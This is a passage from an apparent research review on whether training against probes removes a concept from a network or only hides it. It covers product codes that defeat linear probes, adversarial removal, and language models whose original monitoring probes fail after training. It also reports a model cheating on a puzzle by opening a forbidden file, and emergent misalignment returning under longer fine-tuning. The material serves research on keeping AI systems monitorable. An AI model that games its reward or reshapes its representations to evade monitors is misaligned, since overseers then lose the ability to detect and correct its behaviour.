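for any weights $w$. The head's output cannot correlate with the concept, however strong the code is.

Training also gives a linear head no reason to put weight on the code. Suppose the network is minimising squared error, has fitted the wanted features exactly and has just lost the concept. For a given input, its average error is then $-\beta b$, where $\beta$ is the concept's coefficient in the best linear prediction. Writing $q$ for the code and $\delta$ for the error, what the head could gain from the code depends on

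$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\, w^\top q] = -\beta\, w^\top\,\mathbb{E}[b\,q] = 0.$$

The last expectation is zero because the products of $b$ and $m$ in the four rows of the table are $1$, $1$, $-1$ and $-1$, which add up to zero.

Fel and colleagues tested this by removing the upper block, so that a linear head read the activation directly. With refits every 10 steps, the code remained, and a nonlinear probe read the concept with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 0.50. In five runs with refits every 20 steps, accuracy also ended at 0.50 to 0.51, and the outputs were nearly constant.

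The network's inability to use the code explains only part of the drop, because a network that made no use of the concept would have stayed above 0.60. The rest comes from entanglement, because each refit also deleted part of the wanted features. Without the upper block, the network couldn't end this cycle by decoding the product, so the deletions continued until almost nothing useful was left.

A product code therefore affects the output only if a nonlinear step above it decodes the concept. That step can be a hidden layer or a softmax over many classes, such as the one at the end of a language model. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that such a softmax can leak a linearly erased concept. The proof about a linear head covers only one weighted sum, so it does not extend to picking the largest of many such sums.

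### The background at layer 9 of DINOv2

The closest match in a large network is the LEACE run on Waterbirds described earlier, with the eraser at layer 9 of DINOv2 and every parameter trainable. Linear probes failed at that layer (AUROC 0.44 for the original and 0.59 for a fresh one), while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

The eraser had equalised the average activations for land and water, but their covariances still had different orientations. A nonlinear probe given only the two directions in which the activations varied most detected the background with an AUROC of 0.842. A product leaves this kind of difference behind, as in the earlier example with $(z,\ za,\ a)$.

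Information about the background remains in DINOv2's covariances, but many encodings could produce that, so the evidence does not establish that DINOv2 uses the exact code from the small network. Later layers may have made the background linearly readable again by decoding a product. But DINOv2 processes an image as a set of patches, so attention could also have brought the information back from any patch whose activation the eraser did not cover.

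It is also unclear how much the training contributed. A nonlinear probe fitted before training and applied unchanged afterward also stayed above 0.98, so at least some of the information it used was probably there from the start, as it was in the untrained copies of the small network.

Plain projection and INLP had the same effect at layer 9, where the original probe fell to chance while a nonlinear probe still worked. Penalizing the classifier during training for relying on the background left the original probe at 0.98 to 1.0. Worst-group accuracy with these penalties was 86% to 94%, higher than with the erasers.

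During training with LEACE, a nonlinear probe at the last layer never outscored a linear one by more than 0.004. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that no product code forms in a layer followed only by a linear readout. But they measured these scores before applying the eraser, when both probes scored above 0.96 and the nonlinear probe had little room to do better. The comparison is therefore a weak test of what remained after erasure.

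### Which reader detects which encoding

An experimenter can distinguish a new direction from a product code by running several probes on the same model.

| Encoding of the concept | Original probe | Fresh linear probe, same layer | Fresh nonlinear probe, same layer | Fresh linear probe, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as before | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
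| New direction | Can fail | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Product code, decoded above | Fails | Fails | Detects it | Detects it |
| Product code, not decoded | Fails | Fails | Detects it | Fails |

With erasers, the probes have to read the activation after the deletion, because the old linear encoding may still be intact before it. The table also assumes that the later layer gets the concept only through the layer in question.

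A nonlinear probe can detect a trace of a concept too faint to matter. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a tiny network that compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it first to stop reporting one input, then only to reconstruct the other 15. The unwanted input's contribution to the four numbers shrank about eighty-fold. The AUROC of a linear probe for its presence fell from 0.867 to 0.508, while a probe built from decision trees still scored 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activation's original size lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506. Before the training, when the tree probe scored 0.915, the same noise had barely affected it.

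The tree probe probably benefited from sparse inputs. Each input was zero nine times in ten, so all 15 others were zero in about a fifth of cases, and even a tiny contribution from the remaining input then stood out. A product code is a much stronger signal, at more than a quarter of the activation's size. Repeating the nonlinear probe with a little noise helps to distinguish a product code from a tiny leftover contribution.

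The choice of nonlinear probe also affects how much of the concept can be recovered. Simai and colleagues tested several on their own erased representations. On one set of tweets, where guessing would be right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network recovered the concept with 52.9% accuracy, but a simple method that copies the labels of the nearest examples reached 57.3%.

### Scale, and codes of other kinds

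The experiment on refit frequency used a single seed and a small network with seven inputs and 64 ReLU units. A developer who trains against a probe uses a finite penalty. Unlike deletion, this lets the network keep using a linear code to some extent, which may make a product code less likely to replace it. In the harmfulness runs that Fel and colleagues examined, some of which refitted the probe after every update, a nonlinear probe recovered little more than a linear one.

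A network can also encode a concept in a product of more than two features. Let $z$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, where $z$ is the concept, and let the activation be $(za_1a_2,\ a_1,\ a_2)$. Both classes have the same means and covariances, so a quadratic probe does no better than a constant guess, while a probe that multiplies all three coordinates is always right. Such codes should be harder to find in training, since gradient descent generally takes longer to learn a signal that appears only in higher-order interactions, but Fel and colleagues did not test for such codes.

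A network could also spread the concept over several tokens. If one token's activation holds $za$ and another's holds $a$, each is statistically independent of $z$, and no probe that reads a single token can recover it, however powerful. Attention could bring the two together in a later layer, where a few ReLU units could decode $z$.

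## When training does take a concept out of a layer

A linear probe can miss a concept that a layer still encodes as a product, so showing that the concept was removed requires nonlinear probes to fail too. In a few experiments they did fail, or at least recovered much less of the concept than before.

### An adversary at chance

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to build tweet classifiers that ignore the author's race, gender or age. An encoder, which is a small recurrent network, reads a tweet word by word and produces one vector. One classifier uses this vector for the main task, such as telling positive tweets from negative ones. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the author's race from the same vector.

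Between the encoder and the adversary sits a gradient-reversal layer. On the way forward, it passes the vector on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$. The adversary therefore learns to predict race as well as it can, while the encoder moves along

$$-\nabla L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{adversary}},$$

which improves the task and makes the adversary worse. The adversary is thus a nonlinear training probe with an attached score, and the method updates it at every step.

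Elazar and Goldberg used dialect as a stand-in for a tweet writer's race. Half of their 166,000 training tweets were in African-American English and half in Standard American English. They took the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the text. Both labels were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. The fresh probe predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, whereas the adversary had scored 49.0% at that point in training. On an encoder trained without an adversary, a fresh probe reached 64.5%. They repeated this for three other pairs of task and concept, and in all three the task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

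| Task | Concept | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary | Share of the lead over guessing that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

Adversarial training partly removed race from the representation in the sentiment task. The fresh probe lost more than half of its lead over guessing, while sentiment accuracy fell by less than three points. But removal had looked complete from the adversary's score, and in the gender experiment the fresh probe kept most of its lead. Race was also easier to predict on 166,000 further tweets not used in the adversarial training, with an accuracy of 59.7%.

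A fresh probe could recover race where an identical adversary had failed, even from tweets the encoder had trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg fitted fresh probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not simply learned to hide race in those particular tweets. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets whose race label nearly all of ten fresh probes got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and training may have updated the vectors for those words too seldom to remove the information about race. The adversary also has to adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, whereas a fresh probe trains on a fixed one.

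Making the adversary stronger helped only somewhat. For race in the sentiment task, adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units did no better than the original one with 300. Increasing $\lambda$ or periodically restarting the adversary from scratch didn't help either, and at $\lambda = 5$ the network stopped learning sentiment. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Under the best settings, the fresh probe's accuracy was 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age, and no method removed any of the concepts completely.

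A later paper, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), casts doubt on two of the four pairs by testing the probes for gender and age on new data. On tweets from the same collection by people absent from the training set, the gender probe scored 56.8% without an adversary and 53.7% with one. On other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, almost all scores for either concept were between 48% and 53%, even without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had picked up accidental patterns in one sample. If so, the encoder held little general information about gender or age even without an adversary, and these two pairs are weak evidence about removal.

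They did not retest race, and the race result remains the best evidence of the four. The probe used in training can overstate how much of a concept was removed, and a fresh probe tested on the same sample can overstate how much is left.

### A penalty that the encoder can satisfy by deletion

The most complete removal was at the last layer of DINOv2, in the Waterbirds experiments by Fel and colleagues. Their penalties target the classifier's reliance on the background. Most do not penalize the encoder for representing it, but some of these still caused the encoder to stop representing it.

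Let $g = \langle \nabla s(h), v\rangle$ be the classifier's sensitivity to the background direction $v$, and let $a = \langle h, v\rangle$ be the activation's component along it. In this notation, the simple reliance penalty described earlier (the gradient penalty) and its gradient-times-input variant are

$$\omega_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{E}[g^2], \qquad \omega_{\text{gradient}\times\text{input}} = \mathbb{E}[g^2a^2].$$

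The classifier determines $g$, and the encoder determines $a$. The plain gradient penalty can reach zero only if the classifier becomes insensitive to the background. The product of $g$ and $a$ is also zero when $a$ is zero, so the encoder can make it zero by writing nothing along $v$, even if the classifier remains sensitive.

Suppose $g = 0.5$ and $a = 2$ for some image. The slopes show how hard each penalty pushes on each factor.

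| | Penalty | Slope with respect to $g$ | Slope with respect to $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The zero in the first row comes from treating $g$ as independent of the activation. This is exact for a classifier built from ReLU units, because the activation affects $g$ only by determining which units are on, and a small change in the activation doesn't switch any of them on or off. Fel and colleagues used a smooth variant of ReLU in these runs, so a weak signal may still have reached the encoder.

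The two penalties had different effects on the averages of the four groups (landbirds and waterbirds, each on land and on water). With the plain gradient penalty, the averages moved but stayed apart, and the background remained readable. With gradient times input and a regularly refreshed direction, the land and water averages merged within each kind of bird. By the theorem in *LEACE*, merging the averages guarantees only that linear probes fail. Fresh nonlinear probes also failed, so the removal went well beyond what a linear eraser guarantees.

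Fel and colleagues tried seven such penalties. Some perturb the activation along $v$, by adding noise, deleting the component $a$ or swapping it with another image's, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, each penalty equals $(w^\top v)^2$ times a factor, and that factor determines whether an encoder could satisfy the penalty by deleting the concept.

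| Penalty | Factor | Can the encoder shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 1 | No |
| Added noise | Variance of the noise | No |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients; deletion | Mean square of $a$ | Yes |
| Swapping (Shuffle) | Twice the variance of $a$ | Yes |

The results at the last layer fit this division. The original probe worked as well after training with SmoothGrad or added noise as it did after training with the plain gradient penalty, while the most accurate penalties reduced its performance toward chance.

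In a further experiment, Fel and colleagues isolated the encoder's role by multiplying the training signal that reaches it through $a$ by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. When $\rho$ was small, the original probe worked as well as after ordinary training. Above a critical value of $\rho$, the probe abruptly stopped working, and this value was lower when the penalty was heavier. Setting $\rho$ to zero therefore lets a developer keep the concept readable while the classifier learns to ignore it. These runs tested only the original probe, so we can't tell from them alone whether the concept was removed or moved elsewhere.

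For the background to disappear, the encoder had to be trainable, since with a frozen one all seven penalties left the background as readable as before. The direction also had to be refreshed, or the encoder could have moved the background elsewhere. It presumably helped that the bird alone determines the label, because the task error pushes the network to rebuild a concept only when the two are correlated.

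Deletion also required applying the penalty at the last layer. At layer 9, the original probe still worked after training with gradient times input, although the encoder controls $a$ there too. The formula does not predict this difference, so an input factor makes deletion possible but not certain. Similarly, the erasers projection, LEACE and INLP defeated even nonlinear probes at the last layer, but not at layer 9.

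### Training memorised text out of a probe's reach

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tried to remove the concept of whether a model has memorised the text it is reading. Pythia-70M, a small language model, can recite the opening of a common software licence almost word for word. Rupa and Andy paired each memorised passage with a paraphrase in the same style that the model had not memorised. They fitted a linear probe on all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair, so that it could not succeed just by recognising particular words.

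Their training method penalises the difference between the two activations of each pair along the probe's direction:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{N|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_d^\top\big[h_d(\text{memorised}_i)-h_d(\text{paraphrase}_i)\big]\Big)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $D$ is the set of layers and $\hat w_d$ is the probe's direction at layer $d$, scaled to length 1. Lowering every score by the same amount can satisfy a hinge penalty but leaves this penalty unchanged. A second term in the loss preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text. In Pythia-70M, the penalty acted on the last token after each of the six layers, and Rupa and Andy refitted the directions every 25 steps. In Mistral 7B, it acted after layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

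Training made the models worse at reciting memorised text. In Pythia-70M, the average log-probability of a memorised token fell by 3.25 nats, so its typical probability fell by a factor of about 26. In Mistral 7B, the factor was about 14.

At Pythia's last layer, fresh linear probes were right only 10.7% of the time, averaged over four training runs. Inverting their predictions would make them right 89.3% of the time, so Rupa and Andy interpret the result as a reversal and count the concept as still readable. They warn that an auditor who saw only the low number would wrongly report an erasure.

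Yet a score far below 50% can also be a side effect of successful linear removal. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations of pair $i$, and suppose training has brought the average of all $n$ differences to zero. If the experimenter leaves out pair $j$, the average of the others is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j} d_i = -\frac{d_j}{n-1}.$$

A probe that uses this average as its direction will always rank the held-out pair in the wrong order. The two classes would have equal averages over the whole set, which is what linear guardedness requires. Inverting the predictions would help only with passages from that set. Testing the probes on memorised passages that were not used in training would show which explanation is right.

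There were also only seven passages. With so few, a probe that has learned nothing scores 65.6% on average if the experimenter may invert its predictions whenever that raises the score. When the labels are shuffled, the 95% range for the best score across layers two to six includes even 92.9%. The 89.3% is therefore weak evidence that anything remained.

A penalty on one token also has little effect on the others. A probe that averaged the activations over all tokens still scored 91% to 96% at layers three to five. When Rupa and Andy penalised these averaged activations instead, a fresh linear probe fell to 55% to 57% at those layers, below what an uninformative probe would score by the same method. The best nonlinear probe scored 70% to 79%, but this does not clearly exceed chance either, because it is the best of several probes, with their predictions inverted where that helped. At most,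 these results show that the concept became unreadable to linear probes in the middle of the network. At the last layer, the linear probe was back at 93%.

### Unreadable is not unused

Before training anything, Rupa and Andy tested whether Pythia-70M needs the probe's direction to recite a text. They measured readability as the probe's accuracy at telling memorised passages from paraphrases, minus its accuracy at telling two unmemorised paraphrases apart. Readability at layer four was 0.643, and it fell to 0.161 when they projected the probe's direction out of that layer's activations.

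The model went on reciting the text, and the typical probability of a memorised token fell by only 5% to 11%, depending on the passage. An auditor relying on the probe at layer four would have seen most of the signal disappear even though the model's behaviour had barely changed. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction that reveals memorisation is largely separate from the mechanism that produces the text. Part of the signal had also returned by layer six, because later layers recomputed it from what was left.

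This is consistent with the drop in recitation after training, because a projection deletes one direction without changing any weights, while training changes weights throughout the network and can damage recitation in other ways.

Conversely, a concept can stay readable after the behaviour has gone. Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer to memorise several strings and then to imitate a network that had never memorised them. Its chance of completing a string fell from 98% to below 0.003%, but a fresh probe still identified memorised strings with 92% accuracy. The best probe reached only 66% on the network that the transformer imitated.

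### One layer or the whole model

All of these results concern particular layers. A penalty on one layer depends only on what that layer contains, so earlier layers may keep the concept and still use it.

Elazar and Goldberg saw this when they swapped parts between two encoders, one trained without an adversary and the other trained against five. Each encoder had a table of word vectors and a recurrent part that combined them. They trained a new probe for race on each combination of parts.

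| | Word vectors trained without an adversary | Word vectors trained against five |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent part trained without an adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent part trained against five | 59.3% | 54.8% |

When word vectors from the adversarially trained encoder were fed into a different recurrent part, race was as easy to predict as it was with word vectors trained without the adversary. Most of the filtering therefore happened in the recurrent part, and the word vectors still encoded race. The mixed encoders were still usable for sentiment, which suggests that swapping the parts had not simply broken them.

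Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern across its layers. At the five layers where the penalty acted, the accuracy of fresh probes fell from nearly 100% to between 50% and 71%, with a probe's predictions inverted when that raised its accuracy. The highest accuracy at any other layer was still 88%. These figures are rough because there were only five pairs of passages.

When the input itself determines a concept, a network cannot remove it from every layer. If a photograph shows a duck on a lake, the first layers have to process the lake's pixels before any layer can discard them. At most, the network can drop the background at some layer and keep it out of every later one. In a transformer, this has to hold for all tokens that later layers can still use. The condition is easy to meet at the last layer of DINOv2, where only the classifier follows. A developer might even prefer removal from only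 the later layers, because a probe at an earlier layer could still monitor the concept.

Rupa and Andy found only one intervention that stopped the model from reciting a secret code and also stopped a probe from reading it. In a tiny transformer that had memorised a sentence containing the code, they set the input vectors of the code's characters to zero. The probability of the code fell by more than five orders of magnitude, and the probe was right exactly half the time. No layer could recover the code because the information never entered the network, but the model also lost the ability to tell those characters apart in any other text.

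## What happened in language models trained against probes

Language models trained against probes have mostly kept the concept. After nearly every run, a new linear probe could detect it about as well as before training. The runs differed more in whether the model's behaviour improved and whether the original probe still worked.

### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues trained two models that answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had disabled. They measured behaviour with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful and usable). With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the average score on 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40.

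The models gave far fewer harmful answers when the probe was updated after every training step. Fel and colleagues repeated the training with frozen and updated probes for 50 steps, starting from an average score of about 0.70. The score ended between 0.53 and 0.62 with the frozen probe, and between 0.05 and 0.07 with the updated probe. But by then, the models trained with the updated probe answered only 36% to 52% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Among checkpoints that still answered at least 80% of these requests and kept 95% of the model's benchmark performance, the lowest scores were 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama.

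Updating the probe probably helps because it restores the penalty on harmful answers. Once the activations have crossed a frozen probe's boundary, the hinge penalty is zero and no longer pushes the model to change what it writes. Updating moves the boundary back between the harmful and harmless texts, so harmful answers score above it again. Writing harmless answers also lowers the penalty, and the next update does not undo that. Retraining the probe from scratch after each step worked about as well as updating it.

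The safer answers were rarely refusals. At the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected from the updated runs, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses. When a user requested a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The penalty discourages activations that resemble those of harmful answers, but it does not reward good answers.

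The same method made a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. Libon and colleagues trained it for 30 steps against updated dishonesty probes at 16 layers. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a group of them per layer. These answers stayed coherent. For example, when a user wanted an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model disputed the premise.

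### What an attached score does to the original probe

Fel and colleagues also tested the original harmfulness probe on the trained models. They ran 1,000 labelled answers through each model and applied the probe to the activations. Before training, its AUROC was 0.87. After 50 steps with an attached score, it was between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe had been frozen or updated. A new linear probe fitted at the same layer reached 0.84 to 0.86, so training had moved the information about harmfulness rather than removing it.

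When the same probe supplied only a detached reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. To test the effect of attachment more directly, Fel and colleagues started with a method that takes its scores from a frozen copy of the starting model, and added a hinge penalty on the trained model's own activations, computed with the initial probe. The original probe's AUROC then dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. They ran each setting only once, but AUROC fell in both models.

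Lowering every score by the same amount would have satisfied the penalty without changing the AUROC. The ranking may have worsened too because the hinge penalizes only scores above −1, so it tends to lower the scores of harmful answers more than those of harmless ones. Suppose two harmful answers score +3 and +1, and two harmless ones −1 and −3. If training lowers every score above −1 to exactly −1, both harmful answers end at −1 and the AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.75. The two classes now differ less along the probe's direction, but they may differ as much as before along other directions, which a new probe can use. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and Fel and colleagues did not test it.

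The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, because the gradient passes through the earlier layers. Switching to an original probe at another affected layer would not have solved the problem.

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by opening a separate file that contained the target, which its instructions told it not to do. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When the researchers lowered the reward based on a probe's score for forbidden file access, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

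Attached and detached scores both had this effect on behaviour. With an attached score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates, while with detached scores it was still 0.87 to 0.90. Fresh linear probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two classes at a fixed cutoff. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUROC. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, so a new cutoff might have reversed part of the drop to 0.57.

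The improved behaviour carried over to chess puzzles, which were not part of the training. The starting model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of the puzzles, the model from ordinary training in 99%, and the models trained with a probe in at most 0.4%.

### Milder damage in two other attached runs

A probe can still detect a concept after a model has been trained against it. In supervised runs by Wehner and Fritz, Gemma-3-1B was trained to predict toxic comments, with a penalty on activations that a frozen probe scored as toxic. The original probe's AUROC after training was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it. New probes trained after each run scored 0.973 with the penalty and 0.958 without it.

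But the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour either. Toxic responses rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it, a difference of three responses on 100 test prompts, with a single run of each method. An objective that barely affects the model would be expected to do little damage to the probe, so this result is weak evidence that attached scores are safe.

The sycophancy experiment by Fel and colleagues had a clearer effect on behaviour. They trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which normally makes this model more sycophantic. They measured how often it abandoned its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user objected. A judge model found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and filtering the data hardly reduced the sycophancy.

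In one experiment, a language model was trained with a gradient-times-input penalty on its reliance on a sycophancy direction at layer 17, and the direction was refreshed every ten steps. Sycophancy stayed close to its starting level, and the model kept the benchmark gains from preference training. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a fresh linear probe scored 1.0 throughout. This is closer to the result at DINOv2's layer 9, where the concept stayed readable, than to the result at its last layer, where the same penalty led the encoder to drop the background.

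The change in behaviour came from the layers leading up to the penalty. When Fel and colleagues copied the weights of five consecutive blocks from the penalised model into an ordinarily trained one, the hybrid reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. The effect was largest when the blocks ended at the penalised layer or one layer after it. Copying single blocks from beyond that layer had no effect. Training therefore changed how the model computes the activations passed to later layers, even though these activations still distinguished sycophantic replies perfectly.

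### Scores used only as rewards

The original probe generally worked better when its score served only as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues applied the reward probes to a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B while training a second copy to correct or retract its own false claims. After 360 steps, they used these probes to choose the best of 32 candidate corrections, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often, so the probes could still rank candidates using activations from a model trained to raise their scores. The trained model also made 10% fewer false claims before any correction. The comparison between the two sets of activations comes from a single training run.

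Fel and colleagues rewarded a model for low harmfulness scores along a difference-of-means direction, read from a frozen copy of the model. At the selected checkpoints, StrongREJECT scores had fallen to 0.01 for both Mistral and Llama, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85. However, these models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 2% to 10% for the models trained with an attached score.

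In their preference runs, Wehner and Fritz used a probe even more indirectly. It scored only the original model's responses, before training, to decide which were preferred and which rejected. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. After training, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.977 and a fresh probe had 0.926. When a text classifier chose the pairs instead, toxic responses fell further, to 11%, but fresh probes had an AUROC of only 0.770. Probes fitted before training and held back from it had an AUROC of 0.938 after the probe-based run and 0.866 after the classifier-based one.

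They suggest that probe-based preferences reward a model for keeping the features that the probe reads. But the probe was not used after the preference pairs were made. In both runs the model received only text, and the runs differed only in which responses were labeled as preferred. The gap between 0.926 and 0.770 could also be due to chance. If the probes' test set resembled the 100 prompts used to measure toxicity, it would have contained only 11 to 14 toxic responses, and the gap would be about one and a half standard errors. With one run per method, the comparison cannot settle whether probes disrupt a representation less than text classifiers do.

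*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a probe can become unreliable on the trained model even when its score is detached and used only as a reward penalty.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

The table below lists the main results. Probe scores are AUROCs, except those marked with an asterisk, which are balanced accuracies. A dash means there is no directly comparable figure.

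| Study and model | Training signal | Behaviour | Original probe | Fresh linear probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, Gemma-3-1B | Preference pairs chosen by a probe | Toxic responses 23% → 14% | 0.977 after | 0.926 |
| Same model | Preference pairs chosen by a text classifier | Toxic responses 23% → 11% | 0.866 after (held-back probes) | 0.770 |
| Same model | Supervised, frozen probe, attached | Toxic responses 22% → 35% (38% without penalty) | 0.942 after (0.974 without penalty) | 0.973 |
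| Libon and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Frozen probe, attached | Harmfulness stays above 0.40 | Stops flagging harmful answers | 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Same models | Updated probe, attached | Far fewer harmful answers | – | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Same study, Qwen3-14B | Updated probes, attached | Honesty 0.47 → 0.63 | – | 0.98 |
| Fel and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Frozen or updated probe, attached | Harmfulness 0.7 → 0.53–0.62 (frozen) or 0.05–0.07 (updated) | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
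| Same models | Difference of means on a frozen copy, detached | Harmfulness 0.7 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.84–0.85 | – |
| Same study, Qwen3.5-9B | Probe, attached | Forbidden file access 15% → almost 0% | 0.98 → 0.57* | 0.97–0.98* |
| Same model | Probe, detached | Forbidden file access 15% → almost 0% | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90* | 0.97–0.98* |
| Same study, OLMo 3 7B | Reliance penalty, refreshed direction | Sycophancy does not rise | 0.981 → 0.931 | 1.0 |
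| *Features as Rewards*, Gemma 3 12B | Probes on a frozen copy, detached | 10% fewer false claims | Choose corrections as well as before | – |

Libon and colleagues conclude that a model trained against updated probes can still be monitored. Fel and colleagues applied the same method to the same two models and found that the original monitoring probe failed. These conclusions are compatible because Libon and colleagues used fresh probes fitted to the trained models. The two papers' results for fresh probes agree closely.

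Their procedures differ slightly, in that Libon and colleagues report the result of the best fresh probe at any layer, which is a more lenient test than a fresh probe at layer 19. Fresh probes also scored high at almost every individual layer, though some later layers became harder to probe when Libon and colleagues retrained the training probe from scratch after each step. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which describes closely related experiments, also reports that fresh linear probes worked at every layer.

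The papers differ on how a frozen probe fails. Libon and colleagues describe a shift in which harmful and harmless answers cross the probe's boundary together and remain separable. A pure shift would leave the AUROC at 0.87, but Fel and colleagues saw it fall to about 0.6 with a frozen probe as well, so training must also have mixed the two classes along the probe's direction in their runs. Lowering that probe's cutoff alone would not have repaired it. A developer would have needed labelled examples and access to the trained model's activations to fit new weights.

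### Longer training

The gap between original and fresh probes widened with longer training with an attached score. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC at layer 19 was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. Inverting its scores would give 0.70, still well below the 0.83 to 0.87 that fresh linear probes reached across the layers.

The activations also grew longer, which complicates these measurements. Fel and colleagues excluded a token from the training objective when its activation at layer 19 was more than twice as long as the starting model's median. The hinge penalty can therefore be low because activations have exceeded that length, even if the model's answers are no better. During the long attached run, Fel and colleagues also tracked the original probe only on tokens below this length.

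A reward from a frozen copy prevented most of these changes. On Llama, activation lengths stayed within 3% of their original values, and the original probe's AUROC at every layer stayed within 0.03 of its value in a run without a harmfulness penalty. On Mistral, the original probes deteriorated more in the last few layers. But the text got worse in both models. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01, but answers to harmful requests had grown into long moralising passages or strings of refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Llama only 58%. By 1,000 updates with an attached score, answers had become repetitive nonsense.

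Longer training can also bring back the unwanted behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, to find a few features that could turn this misbehaviour on and off in Llama 3.1 8B. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model whenever those features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy.

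Across six kinds of bad examples, the penalty reduced the wider misbehaviour by 93% on average, while the model still learned the narrow task. But the wider misbehaviour returned when fine-tuning continued longer. The set of penalised features was fixed, like a frozen probe, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that other features or layers had taken over their role. If so, the concept moved and still affected behaviour, which is more worrying than a change that only a probe reveals.

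Deleting a subspace gave a better result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). When a subspace linked to misaligned behaviour was removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed. Because the deleted subspace is fixed, the model can relearn the concept elsewhere if it helps with the training task. The result could therefore mean that this fine-tuning did not need the subspace, or that it ended before a replacement developed. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that deletion is better than a penalty.

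### Why the concept stayed linear

None of the harmfulness runs clearly showed the nonlinear code that appeared in the small residual network. Fel and colleagues fitted a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer to the trained language models, and its AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of a newly fitted linear probe. The gain was similar in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty, so training against the probe is unlikely to have caused it.

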